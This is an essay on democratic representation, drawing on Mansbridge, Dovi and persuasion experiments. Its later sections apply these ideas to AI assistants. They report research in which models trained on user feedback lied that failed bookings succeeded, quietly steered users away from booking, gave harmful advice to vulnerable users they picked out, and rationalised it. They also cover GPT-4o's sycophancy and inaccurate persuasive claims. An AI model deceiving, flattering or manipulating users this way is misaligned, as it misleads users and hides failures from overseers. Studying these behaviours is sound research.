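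The House members disagreed about immigration, and on average people moved toward the position of whichever member they met. If similar people have similar enlightened preferences, members on opposite sides can't all have moved people closer to what they would want on reflection. Constituents' interests may differ between districts, and an average can hide differences between members. Still, this is the result we would expect if meeting constituents helps politicians persuade them, whether or not the politicians are right.

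An anticipatory representative may gain more from the effects on trust and votes than from agreement on immigration. A voter who trusts her will probably give her the benefit of the doubt when something goes wrong. The effects on reported votes were large, but neither reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gain in approval for Levin fell from 0.107 a week after the session to 0.049 three months later. Minozzi and colleagues call the lasting effect surprisingly strong, which seems generous, because the data are consistent both with no decline and with the effect having disappeared.

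Experiments on ordinary campaigning give more reason for caution. Contacting voters long before an election often seems to persuade them when researchers measure the effect immediately, but it usually fades before polling day. Meetings may be more effective. *Policy Deliberation and Voter Persuasion* (López-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2020) studied an election in the Philippines in which parties discussed their platforms with small groups of citizens in randomly chosen places. The parties won a larger share of the vote there than where they campaigned in the usual way, with voters mostly listening. But people who attend such meetings are likely to be more interested in politics than most, and Minozzi and colleagues paid their participants.

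### How far James is right

Ordinary observation is enough to check some parts of the test. Anyone can compare what a representative said about floods with the engineers' report and see whether she mentioned the cheaper plan upstream. If researchers can choose at random who hears from her, they can also measure how much she changes people's opinions on average.

Her beliefs are harder to establish. Her fraudulent case for the flood levy sounds just like the honest mistake, but there is evidence of the fraud, such as the survey she hid and her brother's building contract. Jacobs and Shapiro relied on this kind of evidence in their study of Clinton's health plan. James's claim is too strong here, because others can be caught even if some careful liars escape, as some do in the courts.

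Researchers can only estimate what people would want if they were better informed and how much of a change in their views the reasons produced. These estimates are for groups. An experiment might show that a letter with real flood maps persuades more people than one without them, but it couldn't show whether the maps persuaded Ruth, because nobody can observe her both with and without them. She may not know why she changed her mind either.

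James's argument is strongest on the choice of standard. Suppose a simulation like Bartels's put informed support for selling the pool at 58%, and a Deliberative Poll put it at 45%. Better data might show that one figure was wrong, but both could be accurate answers to slightly different questions. In that case, no survey could settle whether the views of well-informed residents should count for more than what people conclude after a weekend of discussion, so someone would have to argue for one standard or the other.

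Constituency deliberation partly avoids this problem, since anyone can check whether the town held a public hearing and let residents speak. But the councillor could repeat her invented repair costs at the hearing, and residents would still need to know whether the figures were true.

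## Judging the whole exchange instead of the single message

A resident who hears invented repair costs at a public hearing may have no way to check them. But a rival councillor could hire a surveyor, and a reporter could ask to see the builder's quote. In her 2003 article, Mansbridge shifted attention from the single representative to the quality of communication between elections, which also depends on rivals and reporters.

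### Mutual education

Mansbridge calls good communication of this kind mutual education, in which representative and constituents can each change the other's mind. The councillor may know what a new boiler costs, while residents know that the primary school has nowhere else to teach swimming. Even if the councillor is honest, the education is not mutual when only the residents ever change their minds.

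Votes add little to this exchange because they carry little information. Mansbridge borrows a distinction from the economist Albert Hirschman between exit, which means leaving for a competitor, and voice, which means saying what is wrong. A vote, like a purchase, is a yes or a no. A councillor who loses by 30 votes can't tell from the result whether people minded losing the pool, thought the price too low, or just disliked her.

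The exchange includes many people besides the representative and her constituents. A challenger looks for weak points in her case. Her party gives voters a rough idea of where she stands, and interest groups such as the swimming club know things that few residents would look up. Newspapers and broadcasters carry this to people who never attend a meeting, and neighbours argue about it. These participants don't all have to be impartial. A swimming club that publishes only arguments for the pool still improves the discussion if somebody else publishes the arguments against it.

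Judging the whole exchange could excuse too much. If the local paper exposes the invented costs within a day, the town may end up well informed, but the councillor still lied. And in a town with no newspaper, half the residents might believe a rumour even though their councillor is honest. We still need the argument condition to judge a councillor's conduct, and we need to look at the whole exchange to see how much harm a lie can do.

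### Listening again

Mansbridge later developed mutual education into an ideal she called recursive communication, in which each side answers the other's replies. In her slides for a lecture at the London School of Economics, *Listening to One's Constituents?* (2017), she listed the steps as listening, hearing, responding and listening again, where responding means to "change, or say why not".

Suppose people who live on a hill complain about paying £60 a year for a flood embankment that protects other people's houses. Their representative could charge them less, or she could explain that a flood would also block the road to the hospital. They might answer that raising the road would cost far less than the embankment. An ordinary consultation would end with their complaint, or at best with her explanation, so nobody would discuss raising the road.

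Taylor (2017) interviewed Mansbridge in *Lend us your ears* and asked why voters felt unheard even though contacting politicians had never been easier. Mansbridge replied that "two-way" communication usually consists of two separate one-way streams, with constituents making demands and representatives making claims.

She also cited Donald Trump as an example of what she called the bad side of recursivity. Trump had said that he would try a line at a rally, repeat it if the crowd was enthusiastic, and try something else if people looked bored. He and the crowd influenced each other, but the crowd gave no reasons when it applauded, and Trump never had to explain why he had dropped a line. Politicians who test their wording on focus groups do much the same thing in private.

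Mansbridge therefore combines recursive communication with standards from deliberative theory. People should treat one another with respect, nobody should use threats to get their way, and everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence the result. Earlier theorists asked participants to give reasons, but under the revised standards on Mansbridge's slides, participants should offer relevant considerations, which leaves more room for the personal stories that worked for canvassers. People may also argue for their own interests within the limits of fairness.

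Her larger concern is what makes it legitimate for a state to compel people. In the lecture she asked each audience member to imagine having £100 to give her or keep. She would double everything she received and divide it equally among everyone present. With 100 people, each gets £200 if they all give. If 30 keep their money, the 70 givers end up with £140 each and the other 30 with £240 each, so fewer people will probably give next time. An embankment raises the same problem because it also protects householders who refuse to pay. The town has to make them pay, and they may ask what gives it the right to do so.

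Mansbridge distinguishes perceived legitimacy from normative legitimacy. Power has perceived legitimacy when people believe that those who compel them have a right to do so, and normative legitimacy when the claim to that right would survive critical scrutiny. A council could gain perceived legitimacy by frightening residents about floods, but Mansbridge does not count legitimacy gained by manipulation as normative.

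In *Representation Failure*, Mansbridge (2020) describes recursive contact as a way to approach an ideal in which citizens make their own laws, though she thinks even direct democracies can't fully reach it. Her chapter *Recursive Representation* (2022) describes mutual influence and adjustment. This departs from the promissory model, which required voters whose wants the representative had not shaped. In the recursive model, the representative may shape voters' wants as long as they can also shape hers. But the two sides are rarely equal, since the representative has a staff and a mailing list.

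### Who gets an answer

Mansbridge (2017), in *Recursive Representation in the Representative System*, concedes that the ideal may often take too many resources to achieve. She also observes that the most active and affluent donors already have this kind of exchange with their representatives, even in national politics. A senator who takes a donor's call, answers his objection and calls back a week later is doing what Mansbridge recommends, but only for someone who can afford to donate.

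Mansbridge suggests in her slides that online town halls, like those Minozzi and colleagues tested, could reach about a quarter of eligible voters every six years. This would take each member of Congress less than two hours a week. A House district has roughly 550,000 eligible voters, so the member would meet about 440 of them a week. If each question and answer took two minutes, 60 people would get an answer in two hours, and none would have time to respond to it. Mansbridge had doubts too, and wrote "Problem: Two-way?" beside the proposal.

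A smaller meeting can make the whole exchange easier to judge. In September 2020 the Australian MP Andrew Leigh held two town halls on whether to legalise mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses a small amount of a second woman's DNA to prevent a serious inherited disease. His party had given its members a free vote, and he told residents in the invitation that their informed opinions would influence how he voted. He later voted for the bill and explained in Parliament how the meetings had informed his decision. Only 49 people took part, and we can't know how he would have voted without the meetings, but participants could compare his speech with what they had told him.

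In 2005 Mansbridge proposed that petitions be able to trigger citizens' assemblies as well as hearings. In an assembly, randomly selected people study a question and make a recommendation. She also wanted ombudsmen, officials who handle complaints against public bodies, to take complaints from groups and explain how the problem had arisen. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter proposed giving each citizen vouchers to assign to organisations, which would then receive public money. Residents who couldn't afford to answer the councillor's newsletter themselves could use their vouchers to fund a group that would.

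In 2004, a citizens' assembly in British Columbia recommended the single transferable vote for the province's elections. Almost 58% of voters supported the change in a referendum the following year, short of the 60% it needed. Mansbridge partly blames the lack of media coverage, which left many voters knowing little about either the arguments or the assembly. The members had spent months educating one another, but they had no good way to share what they had learned with everyone else.

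Mansbridge worries that such bodies could weaken elected parliaments, but politicians sometimes have a reason to create them. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, a left-wing party won office after promising participatory institutions and then benefited in elections because more poor people took part in politics.

### When rivals correct a lie

According to Diduch (2017), a student who reported on the lecture, Mansbridge acknowledged in response to an audience question that parties and the media don't fit neatly into the recursive model. A challenger who exposes a lie is usually trying to win and may have no intention of reconsidering his own views, but he has a strong motive to check what the councillor says. Mansbridge credits election campaigns with bringing out information that the other side would like to hide.

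In the pool example, 400 residents favoured the sale before the newsletter and 600 favoured it afterwards. If the 200 converts believed invented repair costs, a rival must win back more than 100 of them to restore the original majority. Suppose he publishes the real costs in a leaflet, and 80% of the converts who read it change their minds again. He then has to reach more than 125 converts. If he reaches 150, he wins back 120 and the sale loses its majority. But if 90 of the converts read only the councillor's newsletter, he can reach at most 110 and win back 88. In that case, 512 people would still favour the sale, even though his leaflet was accurate and persuasive.

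A correction can also repeat part of the message it attacks. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Leave campaign claimed that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week. The figure ignored Britain's rebate, which was never sent, and the head of the UK Statistics Authority called it misleading. Opponents pointed out that the real payment was nearer £250 million, which still sounds like a lot of money. Shortly before the vote, an Ipsos MORI poll found that 47% of people believed the claim. Dominic Cummings, who ran the campaign, later wrote that the argument over the number had helped his side by keeping attention on the cost.

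Experiments give some support to the idea that competition between messages helps voters. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that people who heard two opposing framings of an issue gave answers more consistent with their general principles than people who heard only one. But Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2010 that when opposing messages arrived some time apart, people tended to side with the more recent one. The councillor could therefore gain by sending her newsletter last.

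Several members of Congress told the political scientist William Bianco that, given enough time, they could have explained to their constituents why the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act was a good law. They couldn't do it in the short time television allowed, even with their own mailings and meetings, because the advertisements against the law were so much simpler.

### When no rival wants to

Competition fails more completely when both sides benefit from the same mistake. Suppose the town will have to raise taxes whatever happens to the pool, because the council owes money to its pension fund. The councillor says selling the pool will prevent a tax rise. Her opponent says the town can keep the pool without raising taxes. They attack each other's figures all year, and residents come to believe that their tax bill depends on what happens to the pool.

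Either candidate could correct this, but suppose that a candidate who admits the truth alone loses eight points to the other. Her share of the vote would then be:

| | Opponent admits it | Opponent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| She admits it | 50% | 42% |
| She stays silent | 58% | 50% |

Each candidate does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. So both stay silent and split the vote evenly, as they would have if both had been honest, but the voters know less.

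Something like this happened in Britain's 2024 general election. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, accused the two main parties of a "conspiracy of silence" about the choices they would face on tax and spending. The institute could raise the issue because it wasn't seeking votes, but it couldn't make the parties answer. Labour won, and its first budget raised taxes by about £40 billion a year. The new government said the public finances were worse than it had expected, though the institute had been warning about them for months.

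Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, found no reliable connection between competitive elections or media attention and how often legislators voted as their constituents wished. This is little direct evidence about manipulation, since legislators can ignore even well-informed voters. But it is a reason to doubt, as James does, that competition alone makes representation work well.

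### Autonomy as the standard

In *The Good Representative* (2007), the political theorist Suzanne Dovi argues that citizens should look for more in a representative than agreement on policy. She holds that good representatives foster the autonomy of the people they represent, meaning their ability to govern themselves. They do this partly through what she calls critical trust-building, in which a representative earns people's trust while leaving them able to question whether she deserves it.

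Her standard easily handles the useful lie about the flood levy. Ruth's representative interfered with her judgment by giving her a false figure, and we can see this without estimating her enlightened preferences. The standard also handles the honest mistake sensibly, because the engineers' report left residents as able to judge the levy as anyone could have been at the time.

But we have to consider people's interests again when we ask what they need to know to govern themselves. Nobody can learn everything about an embankment. A representative should mention the cheaper plan upstream but can skip the colour of the railings, because residents care more about their money. This is a modest judgment about their interests. She can make it without deciding whether a man on the hill is really a neighbour or a taxpayer, the question on which Disch's objection was strongest.

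Some people would rather leave decisions about floods to someone who understands them. If a woman picks her representative for his good record, and would notice if it got worse, deferring to him seems to be a way of exercising her autonomy. Someone who insisted that she study the flood maps anyway would have to claim that thinking for herself is in her interest whether or not she wants to do it, and she might reasonably reject that claim.

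So Dovi's standard narrows the dispute but doesn't avoid it. People who will never agree on whether the town should have sold its pool may still agree that residents should have seen the real repair costs. Her standard is less useful for judging the decision itself, because after the honest mistake the people near the river had kept their autonomy but were still losing £40 a year.

### What an observer could check

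Wolkenstein and Wratil propose a framework for quantitative research that treats representation as a practice shaped by both sides and looks at what representatives communicate to constituents. To judge an exchange, a researcher would also have to record how constituents replied and what the representative did in response.

Mansbridge's and Dovi's arguments, together with the ways competition can fail, suggest five conditions that an outsider could observe, although neither of them offers a checklist for judging the whole exchange. A town could meet all five conditions and still make a bad decision.

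- The representative gives her reasons in public, with enough detail for someone else to check them.
- People who disagree can reply to her, and can answer her again after she responds.
- Their replies have some effect, so that she either changes her position or explains why she hasn't.
- The people who hear her case also hear her rivals and independent critics, early enough to compare them.
- People can stop relying on her, by getting their information elsewhere or voting for someone else, without losing much by it.

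## How an AI assistant comes to act on what users will later approve

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies train these models partly on how people rate the models' answers, and an answer may change what people think before they rate it. The assistant is therefore somewhat like a councillor whose newsletter reaches voters before they judge her.

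### Training on ratings

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, starts with a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains this model on examples of ideal responses. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely.

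Because people can't score every response by hand, companies usually pay annotators to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, then train a second model to predict which one an annotator would prefer and use that model to score responses. Companies can also use ratings from users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI combines several kinds of score, including correctness and safety, and how it weights them affects how the finished model behaves.

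Suppose Ruth, who lives near a river, asks an assistant whether she needs flood insurance. It could tell her what the old maps show about her street, or that she obviously knows the river well and should trust her instincts. If people in her position tend to give the second answer a thumbs-up, training on those ratings, which don't record why people liked an answer, will make answers like it more common.

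In Mansbridge's terms for anticipatory representation, Ruth asks at Time 1, the assistant answers at Time 2, and she gives her verdict at Time 3. Mansbridge wrote about legislators, so applying her terms to assistants is an inference from how companies train them, and the comparison is loose in places. Unlike a legislator, a language model might not forecast anyone's verdict, because training has already made it more likely to give the kind of answer people approve of. Similarly, if a town tried thousands of councillors and always kept the one whose newsletter voters liked best, the last councillor might write what voters like to read without ever thinking about the next election.

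### When the assistant can change the preferences

The usual model of a system like this is a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, and a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in *s*′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, so the model treats people's preferences as exogenous, as the delegate model of representation does.

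Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. They added θ (theta), which stands for everything about a person that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. What the assistant does can now change both the situation and the person:

T(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

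This is the probability of each combination of next situation and next θ, given the current situation, the current θ and the assistant's action. The reward function now also depends on θ, so the same action can get a different score once θ has changed. A policy can therefore score well by giving a person what she wants or by changing her into someone easier to satisfy.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now scores being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown more of them at 100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals after three rounds depend on which Bob does the scoring:

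| Who scores each round | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is in that round | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

Anticipatory representation is closest to the last row, where Bob judges everything by the opinions he ends up with. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on annotators' ratings works similarly, because annotators judge a response after reading it. This could explain why such training sometimes teaches a model to flatter annotators, sound authoritative or hide information.

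If each round is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the system can gain by changing those preferences, even though this scoring may seem fairer. The system loses 100 in the first round, recovers it in the second and is ahead from the third. A video site uses roughly this kind of scoring when it trains its recommendations on clicks.

Judging by Bob's original preferences protects him here, much as a promise made at Time 1 would. But this standard works badly if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, because the best policy by that standard is then to keep him one and to draw him back in if he loses interest. The standard can also make people unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike being one. An assistant that served only his original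 ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he came to want to stop.

There may also be no original preference to go back to. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of psychology to argue that people often form their preferences while choosing, using tools or answering questions. Ruth may have had no view about flood insurance until she typed her question. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should try to govern how an assistant changes people's preferences over time, since satisfying a fixed set of them isn't possible. This is close to the constructivist view of representation and has the same difficulty, because somebody still has to decide which changes are good.

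Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. One would score everything by a single set of preferences that the designers had chosen as correct, which resembles judging by enlightened preferences. The most cautious would allow a policy only if every version of the person who might come to exist rated it at least as highly as doing nothing. For Bob, that permits only doing nothing. They concluded that each objective either encouraged influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be practical.

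As with the swimming pool, the same numbers can describe education or manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story while keeping the numbers can reverse our judgment of the influence. For example, suppose that instead of encountering conspiracy theories, Bob is a boy taking piano lessons who hates the first lesson and loves the later ones. Many people would think the lessons had been good for him, but the cautious objective would forbid them. Their examples are small and invented, so they prove that each objective can go wrong but don't show how often this happens with real assistants.

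### Training on simulated users

Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' approval. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations, picked out those with especially good or bad feedback, and trained the model on them.

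In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them. A model that answered political questions learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

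Real users would probably not all reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such feedback. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them harmful advice, while still treating the other 98% properly. The councillor's rival can read her newsletter because it goes to the whole town, but an assistant talks to each person privately, so nobody else would see what it told the 2%.

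The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking case, but the trained model learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. False statements are easier to filter out than slanted ones, and Mansbridge's argument condition is hard to apply to speakers who leave things out for the same reason. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often showed no change in the most harmful models.

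When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning in private, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its answer, so we can't conclude that the model meant well. But the finding is a reason not to rely on an assistant's own account of its motives.

The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiments show what training does if such users exist but don't show how common they are. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), behaved similarly, but even these are small by current standards.

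### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too flattering. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, most of them with GPT-4o. When a Fortune reporter asked the updated model for feedback on an outline, it called the material "amazing" and "absolutely pivotal" (Fortune, 2025). According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

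OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained more fully that the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed to the flattery.

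Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those given the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at this stage, and it released the update based on the users' reactions. So a company could stop training on thumbs-up ratings and still end up with a flattering model if it kept releasing whichever version users liked best.

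OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It didn't promise to stop using ratings. In December 2025, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT's popularity ahead of more ambitious research. They wrote that ChatGPT had asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on their choices. Early versions trained this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing the method could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using it because people liked GPT-4o so much.

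The same newspaper reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked staff to make "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean more flattery to increase engagement. That is possible, but it is unclear from the phrase which signals he meant or how much they should count.

### Written principles and the other forms

Ratings are only part of the training. OpenAI says it starts from the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Fortune quotes it as saying that the assistant is there "to help the user, not flatter them". In 2022 Anthropic, a rival company, published a method in which a model uses a list of written principles to compare responses, and the developer trains on those comparisons in place of some human ratings. An assistant trained mainly this way is more like a gyroscopic representative, because it follows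 principles settled beforehand and people who like the result choose to use it.

The likeness holds only if the training worked. In Mansbridge's selection model, voters need good evidence that a representative has the convictions she claims. GPT-4o's written principles discouraged flattery both before and during the April update, so they were poor evidence of how the model would behave. Voters who pick a gyroscopic representative also expect her to stay much the same. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so people who had chosen it could end up talking to a rather different model.

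A public document of this kind also works a little like a campaign promise. Anyone could compare the flattering answers with the Model Spec and see that OpenAI had broken its own rule. Users couldn't vote the company out, but they could complain and switch to a competitor.

Surrogate representation has a counterpart too. Ruth may never rate an answer, and the annotators whose preferences shaped her assistant may live on another continent. Its answers to her reflect what other people liked, and she has no more say in them than someone who writes to another district's legislator has in that legislator's decisions. This may sometimes protect her because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But some of those tricks work well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*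 cites a 2023 Anthropic study which found that models of human preferences sometimes rate a convincing answer that agrees with the user above a correct one.

### Memory, personalisation and longer targets

A defender of current training can also argue that most ratings cover a single answer, and that a model has no incentive to spend a month changing Ruth if nothing in training rewards it for how she feels next month. This is a reasonable defence where slow influence is concerned, but it does little to rule out a quick lie or a bit of flattery. Carroll and colleagues agree that training can't teach a form of influence that takes more steps than the training covers. However, Williams and colleagues got their results with conversations of only one or two exchanges. When they tried as many as ten, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

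Memory could weaken the defence, because an assistant that keeps facts about Ruth from earlier conversations has the kind of background information that the model in the therapy experiment used to pick out vulnerable users. OpenAI says memory has made flattery worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence that it does so generally.

There is still a good case for personalisation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of annotators who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with careful caveats. Training on the average produces a direct assistant that suits the 40% badly. Gârbacea proposes that assistants learn continuously from each user's ratings, corrections and engagement. She accepts that this could lock people into their existing values or manipulate them, and would limit these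 risks with safety rules that apply to everyone. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that such rules need to cover more than obvious harm, because their filter removed the lies about bookings but left the nudging.

After the April update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help if users eventually regret being flattered. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust a site less later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. But for Bob, a longer view makes things worse. If each round is scored by the preferences he has at the time, a system that looks one round ahead leaves him alone, but one that looks three rounds ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for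 simple cases with two possible sets of preferences. If changing a person's preferences would lead them to give higher scores on average than the system could ever get without the change, a system that looks far enough ahead will always change them.

Some users formed lasting attachments to GPT-4o. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. It also reported that some of them objected to the newer model, which had extra safeguards to discourage such attachments. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. A measure of long-term satisfaction would have counted these users in GPT-4o's favour, whatever had caused their attachment.

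## Whether an assistant persuades by arguments on the merits

GPT-4o's most devoted users approved of it, but we can't tell from their approval how it won them over. Mansbridge's argument condition is about how people are won over, and it requires relevant and honest reasons.

Researchers can study persuasion more closely in language models than in legislators. In the field experiments with legislators' letters, they could compare only a few versions of a text. With a model, they can record every word of thousands of conversations and randomly vary its instructions. In most of the experiments with models, researchers told the model to persuade people about politics. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction when someone asks about flood insurance. The results are therefore good evidence of what persuades people, but not of how often assistants use the same methods without being told to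 persuade.

### Facts work better than stories

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults chatted by text with one of 19 language models. Each person first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The model then argued over two to ten exchanges for a position the researchers had assigned on one of 707 issues, and the person rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

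The researchers also assigned the model's strategy at random. They told it in some cases to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to imitate the sympathetic canvassers who exchange experiences with voters. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was just trying to be as persuasive as it could. The canvassing and moral strategies did worse than having no particular strategy. Exchanging experiences has worked for human canvassers, but a language model has none of its own.

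The researchers compared several other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Using a second model to pick the reply most likely to change the person's mind (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.6 |
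| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The method in the second row resembles training on users' ratings, but it trains the model to change people's minds rather than to get a thumbs-up. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

The small effect of tailoring in the last row is surprising, since many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. The evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this effect with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, who found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their result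 on interaction conflicts with that of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found models 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a single 200-word message.

Factors that made a model more persuasive usually also made it produce more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If an assistant changes people's minds by giving them more evidence, it seems to be educating them, at least under the argument condition.

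### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of the claims, using a model that could search the web. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

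The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. Conversations with this combination contained about 22 claims each, and nearly 30% of those claims, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained between five and six claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model makes inaccurate claims because it has to produce 22 facts in a few minutes and runs out of accurate ones.

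This is a problem for the argument condition, which forbids speakers to offer reasons they know to be false. It isn't clear that a language model knows things in the required sense. If it doesn't, its false claims might count as honest mistakes, like the representative's flood figures. But she got her figures from engineers she had hired. A councillor who prints twenty figures without checking any of them isn't quite lying, but we wouldn't call her honest. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk by people who don't care whether it is true "bullshit", and the condition needs a rule against that too. We can apply such a rule to the people using the model, even if it makes no sense to apply it to the model. A campaign that knows its instructions will lower accuracy from 78% to 62%, and uses them anyway, can't claim an honest mistake.

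Accuracy can also depend on which side the model argues for. In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments in Nature on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants discussed the election with a model that supported one of the leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, arguments based on facts worked better than talk about candidates' personalities.

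Although the researchers had told the models to be truthful, in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for candidates on the right. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that such persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". The training text might contain more errors favouring one side, or the checking method might be biased. Either way, the same model with the same instructions could satisfy the argument condition when arguing for one candidate and fail it when arguing for the other.

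The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Voters who come across such a model in a real campaign might not know this, or might close the window.

### Beating the debating champions

Politicians also make inaccurate claims, so it helps to know how models compare with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

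The weakest group of persuaders were ordinary members of the public. The researchers also ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited 56 debaters, all at least semifinalists in major international competitions and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The last group were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

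| Persuader | Points moved, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, AI and canvassers from the firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had spent years raising money for. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

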